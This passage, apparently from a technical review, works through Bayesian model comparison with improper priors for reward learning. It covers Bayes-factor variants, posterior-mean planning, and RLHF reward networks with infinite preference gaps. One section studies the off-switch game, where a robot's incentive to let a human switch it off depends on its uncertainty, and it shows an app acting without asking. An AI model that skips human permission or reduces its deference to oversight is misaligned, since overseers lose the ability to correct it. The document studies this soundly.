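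With other kinds of data, the choice of training sample can matter a great deal. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) describes this as replacing dependence on the constants with dependence on the training sample. O'Hagan gives an example using 15 measurements from Charles Darwin, any one of which can serve as the training sample. The Bayes factors in favour of a fixed mean range from 3.85 to 48,968. Their arithmetic mean is 3,364 and their geometric mean is 20.8. If we invert the factors, average them and invert the result, as Berger and Pericchi recommend, we get 6.62.

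*Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* therefore derives lower bounds, first over the training samples in the data and then over all possible ones. These bounds guard against an unlucky training sample, but they can't reveal the problem with the cyclist's record, because every minimal training sample there gives the same inflated value.

A flat prior on θ is Haldane's prior on p, which Berger and Pericchi discuss. They call it "a quite inferior noninformative prior" and use it to test whether their method still works when it starts from a bad prior. They judge an intrinsic Bayes factor by its intrinsic prior, the prior that would give about the same Bayes factors in large samples. Here the intrinsic prior is the flat prior again, with c = 1/4. This is still improper, and they conclude that the intrinsic Bayes factor does not correspond to a sensible Bayesian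 procedure.

They fix this by drawing mornings at random until both routes have appeared, then training on everything drawn. Some draws stop after two mornings, while others take all ten and leave no data for the comparison. The resulting Bayes factors range from 1 to 28.4 and average 14.1, which is close to what an even-handed proper prior gives. The method still fails in the comparison with the perfect cyclist, who should lose by an infinite factor but wins by about 2 to 1.

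### A fraction of the likelihood

O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids choosing a subset. It trains on the whole record, but raises the likelihood to a small power b, so that each choice counts as a fraction b of a choice. For each model we compute

∫ h(θ) p(D | θ) dθ / ∫ h(θ) p(D | θ)ᵇ dθ,

and the fractional Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' results. The constant c appears in both integrals and cancels.

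For a free θ and the 9–1 record, the upper integral is 1/9 and the lower one is Beta(9b, b). Indifference has no parameter to integrate over, so its result is (1/1,024) to the power 1 − b. The Bayes factor is therefore

2¹⁰⁽¹⁻ᵇ⁾ / (9 × Beta(9b, b)).

With b = 0.1, Beta(0.9, 0.1) is 10.17, and the factor is 512/(9 × 10.17) = 5.6. With b = 0.2, Beta(1.8, 0.2) is 4.28, and the factor is 256/(9 × 4.28) = 6.7.

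O'Hagan suggests three rules for b. The smallest value is the size of a minimal training sample divided by the number of observations, which is 2/10 here. An analyst who worries about misspecified priors can replace the 2 with ln 10 or √10, which gives 6.6 and 6.0. Setting b to 1/10 would fall below his minimum, because one choice alone would not give a proper posterior.

The factor for this record is at most about 6.7, whatever the value of b. As b approaches 1, no data remain for the comparison and the factor tends to 1. As b approaches 0, too little data is used for training to offset the flat prior, so the factor tends to 0 and Bartlett's paradox returns. At b = 0.01 the factor has already fallen to 0.96.

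The fractional factor is less than a quarter of the intrinsic one because the intrinsic factor uses the whole main-road morning for training, while the fractional factor, with b = 0.2, trains on 0.2 of that morning and 1.8 canal mornings. After this fractional training, the learner is 46% sure that she takes the canal path more than 99% of the time, so the other 0.8 of the main-road morning counts heavily against the free model. O'Hagan's method also gets the perfect cyclist right. A probability of zero raised to the power 1 − b is zero, so the perfect cyclist loses by an infinite factor.

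The same methods roughly agree for Gaussian measurements. For the 25 measurements that average 0.6, three standard errors from zero, the imaginary experiment gives a Bayes factor of 18.0 against a mean of zero, the intrinsic prior gives 11.5 and the fractional factor with b = 1/25 gives 15.0. Berger and Julia Mortera, in the discussion printed with O'Hagan's paper, show that this fractional factor is identical to an ordinary Bayes factor under a normal prior. Here that prior has a standard deviation of 0.98, which seems reasonable. Each Gaussian measurement carries the same amount of information about the mean, whereas most of the information that limits θ comes from one of the cyclist's ten choices.

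O'Hagan accepts that his factor is conservative, partly because training uses up some of the data. He suggests correcting for the loss by raising the factor to the power 1/(1 − b), which turns 6.7 into 10.7, and says a similar correction could apply to intrinsic factors. This would raise the cyclist's intrinsic factor from 28.4 to 66, above the limit of 39.7 for any proper prior.

Several discussants doubted that a repair is possible. Michael Lavine and Robert Wolpert pointed out that many proper priors give almost the same posterior as the flat one but very different Bayes factors, so it is unclear which of those factors the repaired one should approximate. We saw this with the 9–1 record when we cut the flat prior off at 50 and at 500.

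Lindley objected that an improper prior can't be combined with probabilities for models. Suppose we ask only whether she prefers the canal path or the main road. The ordinary posterior under a flat prior gives odds of 511 to 1 for the canal. If we treat "θ is positive" and "θ is negative" as two models, the fractional factor gives 28 to 1 with b = 0.2 and 43 to 1 with b = 0.1. O'Hagan replied that this is an estimation problem and should not be treated as model comparison unless the two directions call for quite different prior beliefs. This is good advice, but the analyst must then decide what counts as a separate model before using the method, and that decision can change the odds more than tenfold.

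In reward learning, b is also hard to set because the sample size is unclear. Steffen Lauritzen remarked in the same discussion that sample size is "a fragile concept", and a 50-step demonstration could count as 50 observations or as one. If it counts as one and is also the smallest possible training sample, b and the Bayes factor are both 1, whatever the demonstrator did. A learner that watches someone day by day also can't update the factor by multiplying in each new choice, so it has to recompute the factor from the whole record.

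### Priors from simulated choices

Integral priors use imaginary data in a more systematic way. Salmerón, Cano and Robert (2024), in *On integral priors for multiple comparison in Bayesian model selection*, define them for two models by a pair of equations:

π₁(θ₁) = ∫ p₁(θ₁ | z) m₂(z) dz,

π₂(θ₂) = ∫ p₂(θ₂ | z) m₁(z) dz.

Here z is an imaginary training sample, p₁(θ₁ | z) is the posterior obtained by updating model 1's improper prior on z, and m₂(z) is the probability of z under model 2 with its integral prior. Each model's integral prior is thus the average of its posteriors over small samples generated by the other model.

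If one of the models is indifference, it has no parameter and we can solve the equations directly. We simulate a cyclist who tosses a coin every morning, stop once she has taken both routes, and update the flat prior on her choices. Averaging the posteriors over many simulated cyclists gives p the density

1/(1 + p)² + 1/(2 − p)².

The density integrates to exactly 1. Berger and Pericchi derive the same density as the intrinsic prior of their repaired training samples. With this density, the Bayes factor is 9.8 for the 9–1 record and 106 for the 10–0 record.

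When both models have parameters, the equations rarely have a solution in closed form, so a computer finds it by simulation. It generates a training sample from one model, draws the other model's parameters from the resulting posterior, generates a training sample from that model, and so on. If this process settles down, the parameter values it visits follow the integral priors. These priors aren't always proper. For example, when two models differ only in the shape of a distribution with an unknown centre, the flat priors themselves solve the equations.

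Salmerón and colleagues extend the method to any number of models by adding an artificial copy of each one with a compactified parameter space, meaning one made bounded in a suitable sense. They show that the integral priors always exist when the simulation moves among all the models. This is useful for reward learning, which often involves several rival accounts of what someone wants, none of them a special case of another. Intrinsic Bayes factors are often unsuitable for such models.

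*Objective Bayesian hypothesis testing in binomial regression models with integral prior distributions* (2013) applies the two-model version to logistic regression, which covers one-off choices between two options. The imaginary samples must still lead to proper posteriors, but we can keep simulating a person's choices until they do. The analyst also has to decide which options the simulated person faces. As with the Jeffreys prior, the length of the detours in those options then determines the width of the prior on the value of a minute.

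For the cyclist, this method produces a prior close to one we could have written down at the start. The density of p is almost uniform, at 1.25 at both ends and 0.89 in the middle, and a uniform prior on p gives Bayes factors of 9.3 and 93. In *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, Berger and Pericchi (2001) describe picking a conventional proper prior as arguably about the best that a default method can do, but add that it takes careful work for each new problem. Integral priors may be worth the trouble in reward models with many parameters, where nobody knows what a conventional prior would look like.

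### A record without exceptions

The 10–0 record contains no morning on the main road, so no part of it gives a proper posterior under a flat prior. The record therefore has no training sample and no intrinsic Bayes factor. The imaginary pair still sets c to 1/4, but the area under the record's likelihood is infinite, so the Bayes factor is infinite too.

Both integrals in the fractional factor are infinite too, so we can only calculate it as a limit. If we cut the flat prior off at ±B and let B grow, the ratio of the two integrals tends to 1 and the Bayes factor tends to 2¹⁰⁽¹⁻ᵇ⁾, which is 512 for b = 0.1 and 256 for b = 0.2. For tables of counts that contain a zero, Lauritzen suggested replacing the zero with a tiny positive number and letting that number shrink. If we do this to the number of main-road mornings, the ratio of the integrals tends to b instead of 1, and the Bayes factor tends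 to about 51 for both values of b. The method has no rule for choosing between these limits.

The table gives the Bayes factors in favour of a free θ over indifference.

| Method | 9–1 | 10–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary pair of choices | 28.4 | infinite |
| Intrinsic, minimal training samples | 28.4 | does not exist |
| Intrinsic, drawing until both routes appear | 14.1 | does not exist |
| Fractional, b = 0.1 | 5.6 | 512 or 51, as a limit |
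| Fractional, b = 0.2 | 6.7 | 256 or 51, as a limit |
| Integral prior | 9.8 | 106 |

For the 9–1 record, every method indicates that she probably has a preference, but the strength of the evidence varies by a factor of five across methods. Someone who initially thought indifference ten times as likely as a preference would end up believing she has a preference after using any of the first three methods, but doubting it after using any of the others.

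Methods that train on real choices therefore need data in which a person chooses inconsistently, and they need more inconsistency when there are more parameters. For one-off choices described by d features, a training sample must contain at least d + 1 choices that no single set of weights can fit. With three routes, the smallest training sample is a cycle of three choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

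Good demonstrations often contain no such conflict, since people with strong preferences tend to leave separable records. An intrinsic factor is therefore less likely to exist when the demonstrator is more reliable. The ranked Atari demonstrations in Bayesian REX are a harder case, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. With 64 features, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the whole ranking, and then no subset of the comparisons can serve as a training sample.

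### Scores that ignore the constant

Some statisticians give up the evidence and compare models by something else. The logarithm of the evidence is one way of scoring a forecast: a model does well if it gave a high probability to what happened. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, replace it with another score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Their main example is the Hyvärinen score, which for a single measurement x with predictive density q is

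2 × (ln q)″ + ((ln q)′)²,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to x, and lower is better. Multiplying q by c adds ln c to ln q. A constant has no slope, so c disappears from the score. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (2017) recommends this property to people who use vague or improper priors anyway.

For the 25 measurements that average 0.6, a free mean scores z² − 2 = 7 points better than a mean of zero. With a known variance, this is the same as comparing the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that penalises extra parameters. A well-known flaw of this comparison is that, when the true mean is zero, it has a 16% chance of picking the free model, however much data there is.

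Dawid and Musio avoid this by scoring the measurements one at a time, each predicted from the ones before it, and adding up the scores. With enough data, the true model typically gets the best total. When two linear models are both true, the smaller one scores better, by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. But a simpler model that is slightly wrong can score better than the true one if its errors shrink fast enough as the data come in.

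The score measures how well the slopes of a model's log density match the true ones. A difference of 7 points cannot be converted into odds, and *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015), one of the published responses, asks whether it is informative about the probabilities of the models. Another response, *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015), welcomes a method that allows improper priors but notes that the Hyvärinen score is an arbitrary choice. Dawid and Musio agree that theory gives no clear reason to prefer it to other scores of its kind. The choice of units can also matter again. If the data include a cyclist's speed and her lateness, changing minutes to seconds changes how much lateness counts.

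The larger problem for reward learning is that we can't differentiate with respect to a discrete choice such as her route, so this score doesn't apply to it. The score could apply to how fast she rides or how much room she gives a lorry. For discrete choices, we could compare the weight of her 9–1 record with the weights of records that differ in one morning. The constant c would cancel from each ratio, but one of those records is 10–0, which has infinite weight under a flat prior.

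### Predicting held-out choices

A more familiar alternative is to fit each model to most of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest. Llorente and colleagues present prediction from the posterior, which doesn't contain c, as an alternative to the evidence. In the discussion of O'Hagan's paper, Adrian Smith shows that the best model for predicting one more observation is approximately the model favoured by the geometric mean of many Bayes factors, each using all but one observation for training.

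For the cyclist, we can hold out one morning at a time, predict it from the other nine and multiply the ten probabilities. When we hold out a canal morning, the other nine are eight canal mornings and one main-road morning, and a flat prior gives the canal path a probability of 8/9. When we hold out the main-road morning, the other nine are all canal mornings, so the posterior is improper.

Cutting the prior off at ±B makes the prediction possible, but B then determines the result. The predicted probability of the main road is 0.0024 if B = 50 and 0.0002 if B = 500. The product of the ten predictions is 0.83 times the product under indifference if B = 50 and 0.08 times if B = 500, so held-out prediction depends on B much as the Bayes factor does. With an 8–2 record, any nine mornings still include both routes, so the ratio approaches 1.7 as B grows. A uniform prior on p avoids the problem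 for all of these records, and gives a ratio of 15 for the 9–1 split and 395 for the 10–0 split.

These ratios measure how well a fitted model predicts more choices of the same kind, but a model can predict those well and still be wrong about what someone wants. Suppose one model says the cyclist takes the canal path to avoid lorries, and another says she takes it because she enjoys the ducks. Both can predict her weekday choices equally well, however many mornings we hold out. If the city bans lorries from the main road, the lorry model predicts that she will switch to that road, while the duck model predicts that she will stay on the canal path. We would learn more by holding out her Sunday rides, when there are no lorries, than by holding out more weekdays.

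Average predictive accuracy also gives little weight to rare choices. Suppose two models differ only in how likely she is to ride into the canal on a given morning, 1% in the first and one in a billion in the second. Ten mornings without her riding in favour the second model by only 1.1 to 1. Yet with β = 1, the reward of the water is about 4.5 below that of the path in the first model and about 20.6 below it in the second.

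In his comment on O'Hagan's paper, Donald Rubin described estimating the total population of 804 cities from a random sample of 100. The model that fitted the sample best, by likelihood or by Bayes factor, gave what he called "atrocious" estimates of the total, and a normal model that fitted obviously worse gave better ones. He recommends checking a model on the specific quantity it will be used for. For a reward model, that quantity is how good the actions chosen with it are for the person, which can't be read directly from a record of past choices.

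## Acting on a posterior whose average reward is undefined or set by the prior

A learner that has inferred someone's rewards usually has to act on them. Suppose an app watches the cyclist for ten mornings and then plans her routes. Its posterior covers many values of θ, but it can recommend only one route at a time. The standard method is to average the rewards over the posterior and plan as if the average were her true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir justified this method in 2007, and Bajgar and colleagues still used it in their 2026 experiments, alongside some risk-averse policies.

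### The posterior-mean theorem

The proof is short. Fix a policy, and let T be the matrix of transition probabilities when someone follows it. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next, so V = R + γTV, and therefore

V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R.

The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ depends on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. The value of a starting state is thus a weighted sum of rewards, w · R, in which each weight is the expected discounted number of visits to a state. Averaging over the posterior gives

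E[w · R] = w · E[R].

The expected value of any policy is therefore its value under the mean reward E[R], so the optimal policy for E[R] has the highest expected value. It also has the smallest expected loss compared with the best policy for the true R, because the value of that best policy doesn't depend on what the learner does.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any p-norm of the losses across starting states, but this argument covers only the sum (p = 1). The theorem can fail for other norms because their expected value also depends on whether losses in different states occur under the same reward functions.

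The theorem requires the mean reward function E[R] to exist. If the average reward of some state is infinite or undefined, so is the expected value of any policy that visits it, and the learner has no mean reward function to optimize.

### The average after ten mornings

The table gives the posterior mean of the cyclist's reward difference θ under several priors, with β = 1.

| Prior on θ | Mean after 9–1 | Mean after 10–0 |
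|---|---|---|
| Flat, unbounded | 2.7 | no posterior |
| Flat, B = 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Flat, B = 50 | 2.7 | 26 |
| Flat, B = 500 | 2.7 | 251 |
| Jeffreys | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Normal, s = 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.2 | infinite |

After the 9–1 record, all the priors give roughly the same result. After the 10–0 record, the posterior under a wide flat prior is nearly level, so its mean is a little over half of B. At B = 50, ninety more mornings on the canal path would raise the mean only from 26 to 28, whereas a single morning on the main road instead would lower it to 2.8.

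On an ordinary day, B doesn't affect which route the app chooses, because every mean in the table is positive. B matters when the choice has other consequences. Suppose a flood on the canal path would make her late for work, and the app knows that being late lowers her reward by 10 units. With the Jeffreys prior, the app sends her along the main road, but with B = 50 or B = 500 it sends her along the canal and makes her late.

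The same problem affects rare dangers, where people's choices are usually unanimous. The cyclist has never ridden into the water, so under a wide flat prior the average cost of ending up there is also about half of B. Suppose the path is icy, with a 2% chance that she slips in. The expected cost is about 0.5 at B = 50 and 5 at B = 500. If her record otherwise puts the canal path 2.7 ahead of the road, the app sends her along the icy path when B = 50 and along the road when B = 500. The road may well be the right choice, but the app would choose it because B was set to 500 instead of 50.

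### Cauchy priors and solitary separators

A proper prior does not always give a finite average. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve, has no mean because its density falls only as 1/θ² far from zero. Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommended it in 2008 as a default prior for logistic regression, with a scale of 2.5 for most coefficients, because it allows large effects while pulling estimates towards zero.

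Ghosh and colleagues call a predictor a solitary separator if it separates the outcomes by itself, meaning it is never negative for one outcome and never positive for the other. They prove that under independent Cauchy priors, the coefficient of a solitary separator has no posterior mean, while every other coefficient has one. In reward learning, a feature is a solitary separator if the person never chose the option with less of it, or never chose the option with more.

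The posterior mean fails after the 10–0 record because that record has a probability of at least 1/1,024 for every positive θ. The positive part of the mean is therefore at least 1/1,024 times the integral of θ times the prior density, divided by the evidence. Since the density falls as 1/θ², the integrand falls as 1/θ, and the area under it is infinite. One morning on the main road would make the area finite, because the probability of that morning falls exponentially as θ grows. With several features, other weights could grow with θ and offset this fall, but independent Cauchy priors rarely make two weights enormous at once.

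An infinite mean leads to absurd plans. If the weight on avoiding lorries has an infinite mean and the other weights have finite ones, a route with one fewer lorry has a higher expected reward than the alternative, even if it takes a week. If two features have weights with infinite means, and one route is better on the first feature but worse on the second, the difference in expected reward is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

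Whether a predictor is a solitary separator can depend on where its zero lies. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no predictor that is a solitary separator when coded as 0 and 1 but not when coded as −0.5 and 0.5, so the posterior mean exists under the second coding. This recoding makes sense in a regression with an intercept. It is of little help with choices between two options, where the predictor is the difference in a feature between them. Zero then means that the options have the same amount of the feature, and moving it would imply that the person prefers one of two identical options.

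The result also depends on the joint prior over the weights. If the weights have a multivariate Cauchy prior, which is the same in every direction around its centre, then complete separation leaves no weight with a posterior mean, whether or not any single feature separates the choices. With two weights, this density falls as 1/r³ at distance r from zero, while the product of two independent Cauchy densities falls as 1/r⁴ away from the axes, which is fast enough to make the average finite.

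Ghosh and colleagues compared three priors by simulation: Cauchy, normal, and a Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavier than the normal's but lighter than the Cauchy's. In a set of 30 observations with a solitary separator, the running average of the separator's coefficient settled quickly under the normal and Student-t priors but kept growing for a million samples under the Cauchy prior. The intercept's average had not settled by then either, although its posterior mean exists. In another set, the predictor separated the outcomes at −0.3 instead of zero, so all the means existed, but the Cauchy posterior still had very long tails. Stan's sampler explored this posterior much more efficiently than Ghosh and colleagues' own sampler, and its samples had the same long tails.

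They then predicted cardiologists' diagnoses from 22 features of heart images, fitting the model to 80 patients and testing it on 187. Two of the features were involved in separation.

| Prior | Posterior means of the two coefficients | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 10.02 and 5.57 | 27.3% |
| Student-t | 3.24 and 1.68 | 25.7% |
| Normal | 2.73 and 1.43 | 25.1% |

The coefficients differ almost fourfold between the Cauchy and normal priors, but the predictions are nearly equally good. A learner that only predicts choices could use any of the three priors. If the coefficients were reward weights and the learner traded them off against other things, the choice of prior would matter a great deal, and checking the learner's predictions would hardly reveal the difference.

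Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors when there is separation. Any prior with a finite mean gives a finite posterior mean, because the likelihood never exceeds 1 and so the posterior average of |θ| is at most the prior average divided by the evidence. The posterior mean still depends on the prior's scale. For the 10–0 record, a normal prior with s = 10 gives a posterior mean of 9.8, and one with s = 100 gives 82.

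### The mean and the most probable reward

Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean even when it exists. It averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the person's behaviour, and can itself be inconsistent with that behaviour. They prefer the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single reward function with the highest posterior density.

In their example, an agent moves along a chain of five states. One action moves it a step right with probability 0.6 and a step left with probability 0.4, and the other returns it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to go right. The learner sees the agent do this in every state and has to estimate the two end rewards, which it knows lie between 0 and 1. Even with normal priors centred on the true values, the posterior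 mean gives a policy that chooses the return action in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, the policy is wrong in the two leftmost states. The MAP estimate gives the right policy with either prior.

This doesn't contradict the posterior-mean theorem, which guarantees the best average result only if the posterior is right. Choi and Kim's expert never errs, but their likelihood has a finite β and so allows for mistakes. They show that the rewards that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These rewards form a convex region, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. If the learner raised β until the likelihood ruled out mistakes, the posterior mean would make the expert's policy optimal. The example is therefore better evidence against that value of β than against averaging.

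In their experiments on larger grids, the MAP estimate usually did better than the posterior mean. They used the same likelihood for both methods and measured how much value the learned policy lost. With the true Gaussian prior, MAP did better in all four settings where they could run both methods. With a uniform prior, it did better in three, but in the fourth it lost 1.63 while the mean lost 0.35. Some of the mean's losses may come from the sampler, which only approximates the mean.

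For unbounded rewards, the MAP estimate avoids some problems with the posterior mean but has others. After the 10–0 record, the Cauchy prior gives a sensible MAP estimate of 3.2, although the posterior mean is infinite. But a flat prior cut off at B has its highest posterior density at B, so the MAP estimate is 50 when B is 50 and 500 when B is 500, compared with posterior means of 26 and 251. MAP also ignores how far the posterior extends on either side of its peak, which the learner needs to know when one kind of mistake is much worse than another.

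A learner can also act on probabilities instead of averages. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue that the highest expected return may not be enough where safety matters. They look for a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability exists for every proper posterior, including the Cauchy one, but it can still depend on the cut-off. In the flood example, the canal path is better if θ is above 10. After the 10–0 record, the probability of that is 85% at B = 50 and 98.6% at B = 500, so an app that requires a 95% probability of choosing the better route would accept the canal path only with the wider prior.

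### When one reward model has much larger numbers

If the app is also unsure which reward model is right, then by the posterior-mean theorem it should average the models' mean rewards, weighting each by its model's probability. A model with a low probability can dominate this average if its rewards are large enough.

Suppose that after the 10–0 record the app assigns 95% probability to the duck model and 5% to a lorry model, in which the cyclist cares only about avoiding lorries. The app must decide whether to send her over a new bridge, which saves time but carries lorries. Neither route has ducks. In the duck model, the bridge is 3 units better than the back streets. In the lorry model, it is worse by the posterior mean of θ, which is 26 at B = 50 and 251 at B = 500. On average, the bridge is therefore better by 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 26 = 1.5 units at B = 50, but worse by 9.7 units at B = 500.

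When the record is separable, as here, the lorry model's evidence levels off as the cut-off B grows, so raising B does not reduce the model's probability. The model's average reward keeps growing, so its influence has no limit. After a 9–1 record, the average reward settles at 2.7 while the evidence falls as 1/B, so the model's influence goes to zero. Neither result depends on how much she dislikes lorries.

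Philosophers have met the same problem in asking how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The usual proposal is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the theories' scores for that action, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets far too much weight. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the proposal and looks for methods that an extreme theory can't dominate.

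One remedy is to rescale each theory's values before adding them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* judges several ways of doing this by whether theories held with equal confidence get "equal say". Range normalisation gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options, while variance normalisation gives every theory the same variance across the options.

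The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose the app has 100 routes for the rest of her ride. In the duck model, the bridge is worth 3, an all-day detour is worth −100, and the other 98 routes, including the back streets, are worth 0. In the lorry model, 50 routes, including the bridge, have lorries and are equally bad, while the other 50 are worth 0. The table gives the value of the bridge compared with the back streets.

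| Scaling | Duck model | Lorry model | Weighted sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, B = 50 | 3 | −26 | 1.5 | Bridge |
| None, B = 500 | 3 | −251 | −9.7 | Back streets |
| Range | 0.029 | −1 | −0.022 | Back streets |
| Variance | 0.30 | −2 | 0.19 | Bridge |

Both kinds of scaling remove the dependence on B, since B multiplies all the lorry model's values by about the same amount. But under range scaling, one terrible detour shrinks every other difference in the duck model. If we delete the detour from the list, the bridge's value in that model rises from 0.029 to 1, and range scaling chooses the bridge. The article on normalisation rejects range scaling for the similar reason that it gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two groups. The article tentatively favours variance scaling.

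*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about related work, notes that variance scaling has a weakness because listing an option twice changes the variance but not the range. The post also proves that any method that rescales for every decision can lead to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It therefore recommends scaling once, across all the decisions someone might face, but says this is much harder in practice.

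One can also argue against rescaling reward models at all. Two reward models with the same β share a unit, though moral theories may not, because a difference of 1 in either model always multiplies the odds of a choice by e. After the 9–1 record, her choices limit the lorry model's penalty to about 2.7 units, which is smaller than the bridge's advantage in the duck model. Range scaling would still inflate that penalty and choose the back streets, even though the duck model has a probability of 95%. Rescaling makes sense when an arbitrary cut-off has set the size of a model's rewards, but it discards evidence when the person's choices have set it.

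### Whether to ask first

The posterior-mean theorem implies that two learners with the same mean reward should act alike, however much their uncertainty differs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that this assumes the learner can't find out more about the reward. If it can ask the person, the spread of its beliefs and the scale of its prior also matter.

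In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A person who knows U and never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between this and its best alternative:

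Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ, the value of asking, is never negative. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, both alternatives have expected value 0 and Δ is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Doubling the scale of the prior therefore doubles the value of asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for people who make mistakes. For a normal belief with mean μ, they prove that

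Δ = s² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is strong when the person's decisions respond to U, and it can be negative when the robot is fairly sure of U and the person is erratic. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The table gives Δ for μ = 0, for a person who never errs and for a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1.

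| Standard deviation s | Never errs | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |

Asking carries no penalty in the original game, so any positive Δ is enough to justify it. If each interruption instead reduces the person's reward by 2 units, a robot with s = 3 never asks about an action it knows nothing about, and one with s = 10 always does. Published priors cover this range. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give rewards a standard deviation of 1 "for simplicity", while Bajgar and colleagues used 10 in their grid experiments. A robot built on either prior would inherit a policy on when to ask for permission, though neither prior was chosen for that purpose. With a Cauchy belief centred on zero, the value of waiting is infinite, so the robot would ask however large the loss from interrupting,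 as long as it was finite.

Choosing a very wide prior so that the robot always asks can leave its customer worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy observation of what its customer wants. The customer did best when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making the robot more uncertain increased its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

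A wider prior can make a learner less likely to ask. In the flood example, the canal path is worth θ − 10 more than the main road. After the 10–0 record, the app favours the canal path at both B = 50 and B = 500, so asking helps only if θ is below 10. Asking her is worth 0.56 units at B = 50 but only 0.05 at B = 500. The wider prior makes the app more uncertain about θ, but it also moves most of the posterior far above 10. The app then makes her late without asking, although she has never had to choose between the canal path and being on time.

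## Reward models trained on preferences between language-model answers

Chatbot developers also infer rewards from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a neural network on these labels to score answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Engineers call the scoring network a reward model. We call it a reward network because we use "reward model" for a model that includes a prior, and most of these networks have no stated prior.

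A reward network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the labels, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. For one pair, the loss is −ln σ(θ), where the gap θ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences, so separable choices again leave no finite best fit.

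### Why the best-fitting gap is infinite

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that annotators usually compare each answer with only one other. By contrast, a public ranking of 130 chatbots used 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot. With that many, even the best chatbot sometimes loses, which keeps the gaps between estimated scores finite. When each answer is compared only once, the winner of each pair has no losses, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two rewards grows.

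A reward network is very flexible, although it can't set the reward gap for each pair of answers independently, because all answers share its weights. If developers train only the last layer, which weighs d features, and those features have no special alignment, the layer can separate half of all possible sets of labels for 2d pairs. Real labels are easier to separate than random ones because they follow patterns, and developers often train the rest of the network too, which makes it more flexible. The data are not separable if annotators labelled the same pair both ways, or if there are more pairs than the network can fit.

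*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the consequences for chatbots. RLHF rewards the chatbot for high scores but penalises it for moving away from a reference version of itself. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(θ/τ), where θ is the difference between their rewards. If θ is infinite, the chatbot never gives the rejected answer, however large τ is, so the penalty has no effect.

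*Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) restates the argument and adds that most preferences are deterministic. In practice, a separately trained reward network reduces the problem because it never reaches the infinite optimum. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), methods that train the chatbot directly on the labels, without a reward network, lose this protection.

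Azar and colleagues proposed replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which pulls the change in log odds towards 1/(2τ) for every labelled pair. With τ = 0.1, a 10–0 record changes the log odds by 5 and a 9–1 record by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the changes would be infinite and 22. The squared loss keeps the change finite, but the developer has to choose the target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises using one target for all pairs because doing so exaggerates weak preferences and shrinks strong ones.

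One might think that the exact size of a gap is unimportant once the preference is nearly certain. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show why it matters. In their example, answer j beats answer k 98% of the time, which is a gap of 3.9. One network learns that answer i beats k 98.01% of the time, and another learns 99.99%. The two networks differ by only two percentage points on this comparison. Yet the first gives i a 50% chance of beating j, and the second gives it 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

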